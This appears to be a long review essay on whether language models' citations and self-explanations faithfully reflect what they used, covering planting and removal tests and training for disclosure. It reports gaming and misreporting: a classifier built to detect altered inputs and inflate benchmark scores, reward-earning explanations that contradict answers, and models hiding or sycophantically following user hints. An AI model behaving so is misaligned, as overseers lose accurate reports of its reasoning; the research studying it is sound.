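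Newer models seldom invent sources but still often cite the wrong ones. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three recent Chinese models as research agents on unsolved biomedical questions, and checked whether each cited paper existed and whether it supported the claim. Nearly all the papers existed, except for those cited by GLM-5.1, which invented many clinical trial numbers. Of the 4,649 real citations, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. The share pointing to the wrong paper was 10.6% when a second model judged the citations. DeepSeek-V4 produced almost three quarters of the real citations, so these percentages mostly reflect its performance.

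The researchers found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and giving an otherwise poorly grounded answer. They conclude that the wrong citations come from errors in connecting claims to sources, not from errors in reasoning. This fits the idea that writing an answer and citing sources for it are partly separate skills.

All of these audits compare a claim with its source, which can't establish whether the model used that source. If a model remembers a drug's side effects from training and then finds a paper that lists them, it would pass, even though its citation is a post-rationalisation. The audits would also fail a model that misreads a paper and cites it, although that citation correctly identifies where the mistake came from and would help anyone trying to trace it.

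## Tests of whether a cited passage was actually used

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates post-rationalisation with a model that has two documents in its prompt. One states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the other mentions that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model names Berlin as the capital and cites the first document, the citation is correct whether the model read the answer there or already knew it. An audit of citation correctness would catch a model that already knew the answer only if it cited the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

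The researchers call a citation faithful if the document was in the prompt, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This definition is slightly stricter than the one used so far, because a citation to a paper the model misread would fail the second condition. The audits of citing systems check the first two conditions, but testing the third requires an experiment.

### The planting test

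If a model cites a passage because it used that passage, adding irrelevant words somewhere else shouldn't move the citation, provided the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues turned this into a test:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short cited statement, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for that statement.
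3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

They ran the test with questions from Natural Questions on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The results depended on where they planted the words.

| Passage that received the words | Runs in which the model cited it |
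|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A passage judged relevant but never cited | 57% |
| A passage cited for something else | 55% |

The highest figure counts runs in which someone had planted the model's own words in a relevant passage, and the model then repeated its earlier statement and cited the altered passage. The model repeated the statement 63% to 70% of the time. The paper's abstract describes the figure more broadly, as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, but the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower.

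Command R+ can also attach several documents to one statement, so some of these runs may have kept the original citation and added another. Its prompt template has the model write the answer first without citations and then again with them, which encourages it to look for sources for an answer it has already written.

### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so that a new citation had to replace the old one. They planted the longest run of four consecutive words, by character count, from the model's own sentence.

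In one example, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

Their main addition was a control. A raw rate shows how often the model cites the altered passage, but the model might have cited some of those passages anyway. So they ran the same prompts without the planted words and subtracted:

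attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

When the planted words go into an uncited passage, the second term is zero by design. Removing them restores the original prompt, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer. When the researchers swapped in a passage from a different question, they had to measure the control. Without planted words, the model cited the swapped-in passage in only 17 of 7,625 runs (0.2%).

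The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers first counted how often the altered passage appeared anywhere in the new answer's citations. They had chosen these passages because the model already cited them, so the rate without planting was 100% on every dataset. With planting, the rate was between 79% and 90%, which is 10 to 21 percentage points lower. The high raw rates came entirely from how the researchers picked the passages, so they are not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation.

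A stricter count considered only the sentence whose words they had copied, and gave attributable rates of 11% to 20% for the same passages. Wallat and colleagues also looked for the citation on the same statement, so the control alone doesn't account for their 55%.

### Did training on correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether RL that rewards correct answers also makes citations more faithful. They compared the Qwen model with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other teams had trained from it. All three learned to search and answer questions, with a reward for matching a reference answer. R-Search's reward also covered steps in its search.

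For the comparison, the researchers turned off search and gave every model the same five passages per question. Three of the datasets (Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID) draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text. Each dataset supplied about 500 questions. The table shows how often each model's citation moved to an uncited passage after words were planted in it.

| Dataset | Original Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
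|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The paper summarises the original model's result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. The rate is about that high on two of the three Wikipedia datasets, but closer to one in eleven on the third, QAMPARI. The paper's counts for all four datasets add up to 170 of 1,987 claims, or 8.6%, although its text gives a pooled figure of 10.7%. Like the 57%, these figures measure how often a model followed planted text.

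Search-R1 and ReSearch show no clear change from the original model on any dataset. This is expected, since neither agent's reward depended on its citations.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven percentage points, which rules out a very large improvement. But seven points is half the original model's rate on Natural Questions. The 95% confidence interval for Search-R1 on that dataset runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2, so its rate could have nearly halved without the study detecting it. On RAGTruth, which supplied more than twice as many claims, the intervals are much narrower and exclude a fall of one point or more.

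R-Search did slightly worse than the original model on all four datasets, by 0.7, 3.1, 3.8 and 3.0 points. Only the 3.0-point drop, on RAGTruth, was statistically significant (p = 0.002 after correction for testing three agents). Two further checks weaken the finding. When the researchers planted words in passages from other questions, R-Search did worse on three datasets, but not significantly on any of them. When they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, R-Search did half a point better on Natural Questions, and the differences on the other datasets were not significant.

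R-Search was also the least likely to reply "I don't know" and produced more answers in the required format, so its claims come from a somewhat different set of questions. If it attempted questions where the right source was harder to identify, that could explain a three-point difference. Search-R1's claims, by contrast, come from fewer questions, because it declined to answer 42% of Natural Questions and 52% of QAMPARI.

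Khan and Bhuyan are cautious about what caused these results. The agents differ from the original model in their further training, the data used for it and the use of RL, and no comparison model was trained on the same data without RL. The agents also learned to search over several turns, so they may cite differently when they choose their own passages.

### What planting can show

The planting test gives good evidence that a citation can depend on surface wording. The model had the Ledger article and gave the same answer in both runs, but four copied words were enough to change the citation.

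This doesn't show which passage caused the answer. The model may have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 both times and made an error only in choosing the citation number. Or it may have recalled the name from training and used neither passage. The second citation is misleading in both cases, but the first is unfaithful only if the name came from training.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading, since their prompt told the model to answer using only the numbered passages, and passage 4 did contain the words of the answer after planting. In the Ledger example, the planted text is close to real evidence because "Heath Ledger plays the" now ends a passage about the Joker. The researchers didn't check by hand how many other cases were like this. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a preference for text in that position could have contributed.

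A model can pass the test and still post-rationalise. If it answers "Berlin" from memory and then carefully looks for a document that states the capital, copied fragments elsewhere won't mislead it. The researchers propose using the test as a penalty during RL, but this might teach a model to ignore copied fragments without making it any more likely to cite what it used.

An experiment on a model's internal activations supports the surface-wording explanation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with a relevant document and then with an irrelevant one. They copied activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence. When the document says "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asks for Uganda's capital, much of the preference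 for citing seems to depend on the model matching "Uganda" in the question to "Uganda" in the document.

The activations at the point where the model gives its answer were not among the strongest influences on citing. Amplifying the parts that promote citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether answers were correct. So whether this model cites can change without its answer changing. But van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces its answer, and citing and answering may still share components. The main experiments used one small model and one document at a time.

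### Limits of the removal test

Removal tests come closer to measuring cause because they change the evidence itself, but they leave the model with unnatural text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example of how this distorts the scores. Suppose a model is trained to classify the sentiment of single words, then tested by replacing the word with a blank symbol. The model never saw that symbol in training, so its prediction depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights, yet every importance score compares the model's original prediction with this one.

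Their remedy is to include inputs with most of the words removed during training, so that the model becomes familiar with them. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. The extra training also changes the model being tested, which is awkward for a developer who wants to examine a finished system.

Because the altered inputs look unnatural, a model can also detect them and inflate its score. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, added a detector to a film-review classifier that recognises when someone has deleted either the highlighted words or everything except them. On normal reviews, the system gives the same predictions and highlights as before. On altered reviews, it outputs whatever confidence will score best. The necessity score for one set of highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score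 for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any method scored without the trick. The researchers built the trick deliberately, so the result doesn't show that a model would find it unaided. But using the removal test as a training reward creates an incentive for the model to treat altered text differently.

*From Plausible to Actionable* raises two objections specific to language models, which may refuse to answer when the text looks odd, or ignore the input and answer from memory. The second seems to me more a test result than an objection, because if a model highlights a phrase and gives the same answer without it, the highlight may well be unfaithful, as the paper accepts.

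The exception is when the input contains the same fact twice. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied long documents with charts and tables. In one report, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections (92%) appears in a chart and the text beside it on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. For about a fifth of the questions in one benchmark, the fact was repeated somewhere that the answer key didn't list.

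The researchers took questions that models had answered correctly and covered the fact at the location given in the answer key, then covered every copy of it they had found. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 86% of the answers stayed correct after the first step and 31% after the second. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of correct answers depended on the fact but not on that one location. The test used only 25 to 32 questions per model, chosen because the fact had copies, but covering the fact had a much larger effect than covering random text of the same size.

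Yuan and colleagues distinguish three things a tester might want to know: whether the model needed a particular passage, whether it needed the fact, and which passage it read. Covering the passage tests the first, and covering every copy of the fact tests the second. Neither test shows which passage the model read, because a model that read the fact in a chart would behave the same way under both as one that read it in a sentence.

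ContextCite, the method behind some of SelfCite's training labels, is also less reliable when a fact appears more than once. In those cases, it gave the passage in the answer key about a third of the usual score because it split the credit among the copies.

Removal tests need controls, just as planting tests do. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) tested agents that explore a network of linked facts before answering. Removing the items that an agent had cited reduced its accuracy from 76% to 36%, whereas accuracy was 84% when the same number of random items were removed. So the citations identified something the agent needed, but they were often incomplete. One version of the agent had to submit its evidence before it could answer, much as HoT puts the tagged question first. When it had only its cited items, its accuracy fell from 80% to 28%. The study had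 only 25 questions, and there was no sign in it that naming evidence first makes the evidence more complete.

A passage may have affected an answer even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *ProvenAI* that removing a document can shift a model's probabilities a good deal without changing the most likely word. In their worked example, one cited source had weak influence and seven uncited sources changed the output. The count of seven means little, though, because their threshold is meant to label about half the documents as influential in every case.

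A third approach avoids some of these problems by planting a false fact in the passage. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave models passages stating, for example, that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" almost certainly got it from the passage, so a good highlight should mark it. The researchers tested four ways of computing highlights from a model's behaviour or internals. All four became less accurate as the passages got longer, and with two passages they tended to favour one position over the other. Sun's thesis also concludes that highlights that score well on removal tests aren't necessarily good indicators of which context a model used.

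### Testing a highlighted question

These tests could be applied to highlights. Suppose a trained model is given the maths problem from the HoT paper (the maximum of ab²c³d⁴ if a = 10 and b = c = d = 0), tags the final condition and answers 0. The table lists some changes a tester could make and the result to expect from each if the model really uses the condition.

| Change to the question | Expected result |
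|---|---|
| Delete only "b = c = d = 0" | Still 0 |
| Delete the whole condition | 27,648 |
| Change it to a = 7, b = c = d = 1 | 7 |
| Add "An earlier exercise also had b = c = d = 0" | 0, with the tag still on the condition |
| Add "An earlier exercise used the same letters" | 0, with the tag still on the condition |

After the first change, the model can still work out the missing fact. The four numbers add up to 10, so if a = 10, the other three must add up to zero. A tester who made only this change would wrongly conclude that the highlight didn't matter. Deleting the whole condition prevents this and leaves an ordinary textbook problem, so the text still reads naturally.

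Changing the condition is the most informative step because different ways of answering give different results. A model that reads the new condition should answer 7, one that falls back on the familiar version of the problem will answer 27,648, and one that has memorised the answer to this particular question will answer 0. If the model tags the new condition but answers 27,648, the highlight is unfaithful.

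The last two rows are the planting test and its control. If the tag moves to the sentence about the earlier exercise only when that sentence contains the equation, the highlight depends on the wording. The tester should count a moved tag separately from an extra one, since HoT allows both, and should vary the new sentence's position. Deleting the sentence about the same letters is also a control for the removal test, because it shouldn't affect the answer.

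A model could pass one test and fail the other. It might answer 7 when the condition changes, but move its tag to the earlier exercise when the equation appears there. Its answer would then depend on the right fact, but its highlight would depend on matching text. Running the same questions on a prompted model and a fine-tuned copy would show whether training had made this mismatch more or less common. Khan and Bhuyan's experience suggests using at least several hundred questions, and more to detect a change of a few points.

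No published study appears to have run either test on models fine-tuned to write HoT highlights. Nguyen and colleagues measured their fine-tuned models' accuracy and attention, and ReFIne corrupted facts that the model had written but did not alter the question.

The closest example is a removal test by Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They trained two models to name the one input word that mattered most to a classification, then replaced that word with "REDACTED" and checked whether the label changed. When the models classified short posts by sentiment, the share of labels that changed rose after training from 12.0% to 30.0% for the smaller model and from 14.0% to 25.5% for the larger one. On news topics, the smaller model got worse, falling from 24.8% to 19.9%.

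A score of 30% may be close to the most that redacting one word can achieve. For their training labels, Doi and colleagues tried redacting each word in turn and kept the one whose removal reduced the model's confidence most. Redacting even those words changed the smaller model's label in only 34.2% of a sample of sentiment examples. In most of the others, the rest of the post presumably still made the sentiment clear.

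## Training explanations on the model's own behaviour

A developer can run a removal test on a model and then train the model to report the result. The correct explanation for the widget problem includes the shift length if deleting "8-hour shift" changes the model's answer, and omits it otherwise. SelfCite uses a similar measurement to rank citations, but several groups have trained models to state the result in a self-explanation, which is a model's own statement of what in the input influenced its output.

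These labels describe one particular model and need no human annotators. Their main weakness is that they become stale when training changes the behaviour they describe.

### Naming the word that mattered most

Doi and colleagues made their labels with the word-erasure method of Li, Monroe and Jurafsky. For each word w in an input x, they calculated:

I(w | x) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x₋w)

Here ŷ is the class the model chose, right or wrong, and x₋w is the input with "REDACTED" in place of w. For example, the model classifies the sentence "I hate waking up early" as negative. If the probability of "negative" is 0.95 given the full sentence, 0.55 without "hate" and 0.94 without "early", then the influence of "hate" is 0.40 and that of "early" is 0.01, so "hate" becomes the label. The social media posts in the study average 13 words, so each label takes about 13 extra runs of the model.

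The researchers used this word in three styles of explanation. In the attribution style, the model names the word. In the redaction style, it rewrites the sentence with the word blacked out. In the counterfactual style, it replaces the word with one that should flip the classification, as in "I love waking up early". An explanation passes if the edit it describes changes the model's classification.

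Doi and colleagues trained Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, separately for each style and task. The tasks were judging the sentiment of posts, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and sorting news headlines by topic. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed before and after training.

| Model and task | Attribution | Redaction | Counterfactual |
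|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment | 12.0 → 30.0 | 10.2 → 27.1 | 17.3 → 24.1 |
| 7B, entailment | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 7.6 → 17.0 |
| 7B, news topics | 24.8 → 19.9 | 23.7 → 32.3 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| 13B, sentiment | 14.0 → 25.5 | 11.0 → 20.4 | 30.3 → 59.5 |
| 13B, entailment | 17.7 → 29.9 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 24.3 → 19.2 |
| 13B, news topics | 18.5 → 28.1 | 14.9 → 26.5 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and the average rose from 17.6% to 29.9%. Copies trained only on the correct classifications averaged 14.5%, slightly below the original models, so practice at the tasks doesn't explain the improvement.

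The scores are still low, and only one of the 18 is above 50%. Counterfactuals can score higher than the other two styles because they replace a word with one that can push the verdict the other way, while the other styles only remove a word. On sentiment, the larger model's counterfactuals passed 59.5% of the time after training, although only 43.5% of a sample of its training examples had passed.

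The paper reports no significant loss of classification accuracy, but its figures show one. After attribution training on news topics, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger one. The training labels therefore no longer described many of the decisions both models were making. The larger model's explanations improved even though it lost just as much accuracy, so the loss doesn't by itself explain why the smaller model's explanations on news got worse.

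Attribution training transferred best. After learning to name words in the sentiment task, the larger model improved by 7.2 points on entailment and 4.4 on news topics, whereas the other two styles gave little benefit on new tasks. Attribution was also the only style in which the trained models did consistently better when they named two, three or more words. Learning one style did help with the others. For example, a model trained to name words also got better at writing counterfactuals.

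It's less clear what the models learned. Their successful explanations often included words like "not" and "hate" for sentiment, and "Iraq" and "Google" for news. Doi and colleagues take this variety as a sign that the models aren't relying on a fixed trick. But anyone could guess that "hate" matters when judging sentiment, so a model could improve a good deal by learning which words affect classifiers in general. The study didn't test whether a different model could learn the same explanations equally well.

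### Mentioning an insertion only when it mattered

The effect of an arbitrary insertion is harder to guess. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues inserted either a single word that fits the grammar, such as "secretly" in "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report", or an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with and without each insertion, and balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the model's decision.

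An explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the decision, or omits one that didn't. Otherwise it earns 0. To evaluate a whole dataset, the researchers used the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose 100 explanations fall into these groups:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the decision | 40 | 10 |
| Did not change it | 10 | 40 |

The correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6, and the average reward is 0.8. A model that mentioned every insertion would earn an average reward of only 0.5, and its mentions would not show which insertions had influenced it. In this respect the reward is better than ReFIne's hint test, which a model could pass by listing everything.

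The researchers first used SFT to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models got much better at this, but when asked to explain a decision in their own words, they still gave generic explanations that left out the insertion.

RL on written explanations did teach disclosure. The table gives the correlation before and after RL, with each model tested on the kind of insertion it was trained on.

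| Insertion and test data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, familiar datasets | 0.05 → 0.54 | 0.21 → 0.40 |
| Random words, new datasets | −0.07 → 0.07 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Opinions, familiar datasets | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 0.61 |
| Opinions, new datasets | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The paper describes the transfer to new datasets as consistent, which somewhat overstates the results. Qwen kept all of its skill with opinions and Llama kept some, but neither kept much of its skill with random words.

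Some of the paper's other numbers are unreliable. The main text gives SFT and RL identical scores on opinions (0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen), but the appendix shows that both numbers are RL scores and gives Qwen's SFT score as 0.592. Llama's SFT results look mislabelled, because as printed each version does best on the kind of insertion it wasn't trained on. The evidence that SFT teaches detection therefore depends mainly on Qwen's results.

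The text and appendix also differ on transfer between kinds of insertion. According to the text, Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on opinions, and the researchers suggest it had learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. In the appendix, 0.178 is the score of the model trained on opinions and tested on random words, up from 0.048. The model trained on random words and tested on opinions scored only 0.057, up from 0.038. Qwen showed no clear transfer in either direction. If the appendix is right, there is very little evidence for an abstract rule.

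The reward also depends on exact wording. In one question, Qwen had to decide whether a description of a model posing as a footballer implies that she "is smilingly doing a shoot". Adding "smilingly" changed its answer from yes to maybe. Before training, Qwen explained that the description didn't establish that she was smiling. This was a good explanation, but it received no reward because it didn't include the word "smilingly". A trained version gave almost the same explanation with the word included and received the full reward.

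In another example, Llama answered that Remy would want to make sure some directions were accurate. Its explanation after training was that Remy wouldn't worry about accuracy or about organising the directions in a "tutorially" fashion. This contradicts the answer, but it earned the full reward because it mentioned "tutorially", the inserted word. An explanation can therefore mention an insertion without correctly describing what it did, though two examples are too few to tell how common such errors are.

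More fundamentally, it is unclear which model's decisions the scores describe. According to one passage, the evaluation used the trained model's current decisions, but according to the limitations section, it used decisions the original model made before training. If the limitations section is right, a model could score well by accurately describing how it used to behave. The researchers acknowledge that the labels may be out of date, but they didn't measure how much the models' decisions had changed.

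### Disclosing hints in reasoning and answers

SFT probably failed to teach disclosure because the training examples contained only yes-or-no answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models on examples of disclosure. They ran a model on a question with a hint and again without it. A second model, the simulator, read the response given with the hint, including its reasoning, and predicted the answer without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence. Training then made the rewritten reasoning more likely and the original less likely.

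In one example, a woman describes eating a doughnut that her husband was saving, asks whether this was wrong and adds that she thinks the answer is no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no, but it answered yes when the prompt left out her opinion. Before training, the model mentioned her opinion in its reasoning but justified the answer on other grounds. After training, it still deferred to her but showed this in its reasoning, where it argued for yes and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

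On entailment questions, the share of influential hints that the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87%, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the harmless ones. Prompting produced much smaller gains. Rewriting also worked better than pure RL with the same measure of success. On hints absent from training, the combined score for catching influential hints and ignoring harmless ones was 81% with rewriting and about 67% with RL. So supervised examples that include disclosure can teach a model to disclose.

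The method was much less effective on other kinds of change. When Hase and Potts replaced hints with related questions (asking for the least instead of the most, for example), the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from more predictable answers, not better reasoning. For hints against an answer, the combined score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour. They also saw no transfer between training on hints and training on related questions.

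Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, moved the disclosure into the final answer, where users are more likely to read it. Most of the eleven frontier models they tested rarely credited supplied information that had influenced their answers, while the rest credited information that hadn't. Their training method, CREDIT, uses labels from counterfactual runs. It substantially improved attribution in four open models and did better than training the reasoning instead. Of these methods, CREDIT comes closest to highlighting, because the model includes the attribution in its answer without being asked.

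### Comparing self-explanation with an outside model

A model trained to predict which hints change its answers could learn to do this by finding patterns in the labels, as an outside observer would. It could also use information about its own workings that the observer doesn't have, which researchers call privileged access. They usually test for this by training a second model on the same labels. If the first model has privileged access, it should explain its own answers better than the second model explains them.

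In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict Qwen's behaviour, and Qwen was more accurate. In one test, the models saw multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: B" and had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint and what it would be. Qwen got both right 83.4% of the time after training, compared with 58.1% for Llama and 8.9% for untrained Qwen. Qwen was also better at predicting the effect of activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal activations with those from a different input (64.0% against 54.1% for Llama).

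However, the researchers kept the original Qwen fixed and trained a copy to explain it. Their results show how well the copy describes the original, not how well it describes its own current behaviour. They acknowledge this, and their choice is reasonable for studying the original model, but a developer who deploys the copy needs explanations of the copy.

Later findings on privileged access conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how each would behave after changes to realistic prompts. Training improved their judgements on new cases, but each model learned to judge claims about the other just as well as claims about itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that without special training, models' explanations of themselves helped predict their behaviour more than explanations from other model families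 did, even when the other models were stronger.

The type of question may account for some of this. To predict what Qwen would answer without a hint, Qwen can answer the question, whereas Llama has to guess what Qwen would choose. Qwen has no such advantage when the claim is about a general tendency, because Llama can learn the tendency from examples. An older study, *Looking Inward* (2024), found evidence that models can learn to predict their own behaviour, but they struggled when the behaviour involved long outputs such as stories.

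In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined tests in which a language model predicts labels derived from its internal activations. Simple classifiers with access only to the input words matched the language model's accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the original labels so that the text gave no clue, the language model did little better than always choosing the most common label. Labels that come from inside a model may therefore still be predictable from the text, as "hate" is in the sentiment task.

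Singh and colleagues also describe a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice according to randomly generated numbers. The models could then report those weights accurately. They couldn't have worked out random weights from common sense, so this is better evidence of self-knowledge. It doesn't show whether the models observed the weights as they used them or had stored a description of them.

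An accurate explanation helps a reader check an answer whether or not it depends on the model's privileged access to its own workings. Such access matters more when the model's behaviour changes, because a learned description of the old behaviour would then be wrong.

### Explanations that follow the model's current behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens in that case. Like Li's team, with which they share several members, they trained Qwen3-8B to predict what would happen if someone removed a hint. They took every label from the original model and never updated it, but they tested the trained model against its own current behaviour. Their loss has two terms:

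L = E[ −log p_θ(e | q) ] + λ E[ D_KL( p₀(y | x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) ) ]

The first term trains the model to give explanation e when asked a question q about the hint. The second penalises it for answering ordinary questions x differently from the original model p₀, and λ controls how strong that penalty is.

The penalty reduces changes in behaviour but doesn't eliminate them, so labels based on the original model's behaviour can become wrong during training. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it. The label is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B in both cases, the label is wrong because removing the hint no longer changes the answer.

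When the stale label and the current behaviour disagreed, the trained model's explanations favoured its current behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions. They did so 82% of the time for moral judgements of Reddit posts, where the framing varied, and 63% of the time for decisions about whether to refuse a request, where the user's stated role varied. The model had learned to describe behaviour that appeared in none of its training labels. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The opposite is decoupling, in which a model's explanations no longer vary with what influences its answers.

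Without the second term, the model's behaviour drifted much further and the result reversed, with its explanations matching the original model better than the trained one. A developer who trained only on explanation labels could end up with a model whose explanations accurately describe how it behaved before training, rather than how it behaves now.

To test whether the trained model's behaviour had simply become easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on up-to-date labels for the trained model. The fresh copy predicted the trained model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, while the trained model predicted its own correctly about 88% of the time, despite having learned from outdated labels. The researchers found the same pattern in four other models, including a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

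### Evidence from inside the model

Guo and colleagues suspected that the trained model was reusing the computation that produces its answers to produce its explanations. They tested this by activation patching. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint, where the model's behaviour differed, and copied activations from one run into the other at a particular layer and token. They then measured how far each copy moved the answer and the explanation:

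effect = (score after patching − target's score) / (source's score − target's score)

If an output has a score of 2 for the target question, 6 for the source question and 3 after patching, the effect is (3 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.25. An effect of 1 means that patching fully reproduced the source's output.

Patching mostly changed the explanation in the same places where it changed the answer. The correlation was 0.89 for the model trained with the behaviour penalty, 0.527 for the model trained without it and about 0.20 for the original model. The original model is a useful control, since its low correlation shows that the higher ones don't arise just because both outputs depend on the same question.

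This is the best evidence so far that training can connect explanations to what drives an answer, but it is incomplete. In one patching direction, the researchers found a positive correlation between the explanation and the model's answer without a hint. In the other they found none, and they can't yet explain the difference. This gap matters because a correct explanation of a hint's effect depends on the model's answers with and without the hint.

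### What keeps explanations tied to behaviour

Guo and colleagues' main hypothesis is that coupling appears when the labels stay close enough to the model's current behaviour throughout training. One reason to expect this is that if most labels are still correct, the easiest way for the model to fit them may be to work out its answers with and without the hint and compare them. That procedure will give the current answer even where a label is stale. If too many labels are wrong, the procedure no longer fits them.

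Several results support the hypothesis. Coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005, around the point where the penalty began to hold behaviour steady. In another experiment, the researchers regenerated the labels at every step and deliberately made some wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched current behaviour and collapsed at 60%.

The 70% threshold depends on the learning rate, which the researchers set to five times its usual value for this experiment because wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate. They also trained Qwen on Llama's labels, which agreed with Qwen's own only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still matched its current behaviour better than they matched the labels, but accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, so borrowed labels are usable but clearly worse. Llama's labels may do less harm than random errors because two models that disagree still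 tend to respond to hints in similar ways.

The effect of the learning rate is evidence against the hypothesis. Higher rates moved the model further from its original behaviour, which should have weakened coupling. Instead, the explanations favoured the model's current behaviour more strongly, though they became less accurate overall. At the lowest rate tested, they no longer favoured it. The researchers list this as an open problem and suggest that a high rate may lead the model to reuse the computation behind its answers.

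The fine-tuning method also mattered. With LoRA, the preference appeared only when the set of added weights was large (a rank of 96 or more). Doi and colleagues used a rank of 64, and Hase and Potts used 32. Their tasks and models differ from Guo's, so the lower ranks don't show that their explanations were decoupled. But Guo's result is a reason not to assume that low-rank LoRA will produce coupling.

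The studies handle changes in behaviour in quite different ways:

| Study | Source of the labels | What limits changes in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Doi and colleagues | Original model, once | General training data mixed in |
| *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* | Original model, once | No specific measure reported |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed original model | The explained model doesn't train |
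| Hase and Potts | Current model, each round | The model's own answers mixed in |
| Guo and colleagues | Original model, once | A penalty for changed answers |

The safest approach is probably to limit changes in behaviour and also refresh the labels, as Hase and Potts did. Guo's results suggest that developers can refresh the labels less often than they might fear. With the penalty, explanations even kept up with other training done at the same time. Guo and colleagues taught a model answers to nonsense science questions without giving it any explanations for them. Its explanations of how hints affected its answers were right 90.5% of the time on those questions and 79.8% of the time on new nonsense questions.

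### From one hint to free highlighting

These results mostly come from questions about a single, known part of the input. Guo identifies the hint for the model and asks what would happen without it, whereas a highlighting model has to find the important phrases itself. An input with 40 phrases has 40 possible single deletions and 780 possible pairs, and pairs matter when two phrases carry the same fact. Doi and colleagues' attribution task is closer to highlighting because the model chooses a word from the whole input. After training, its choices passed between 20% and 46% of the time.

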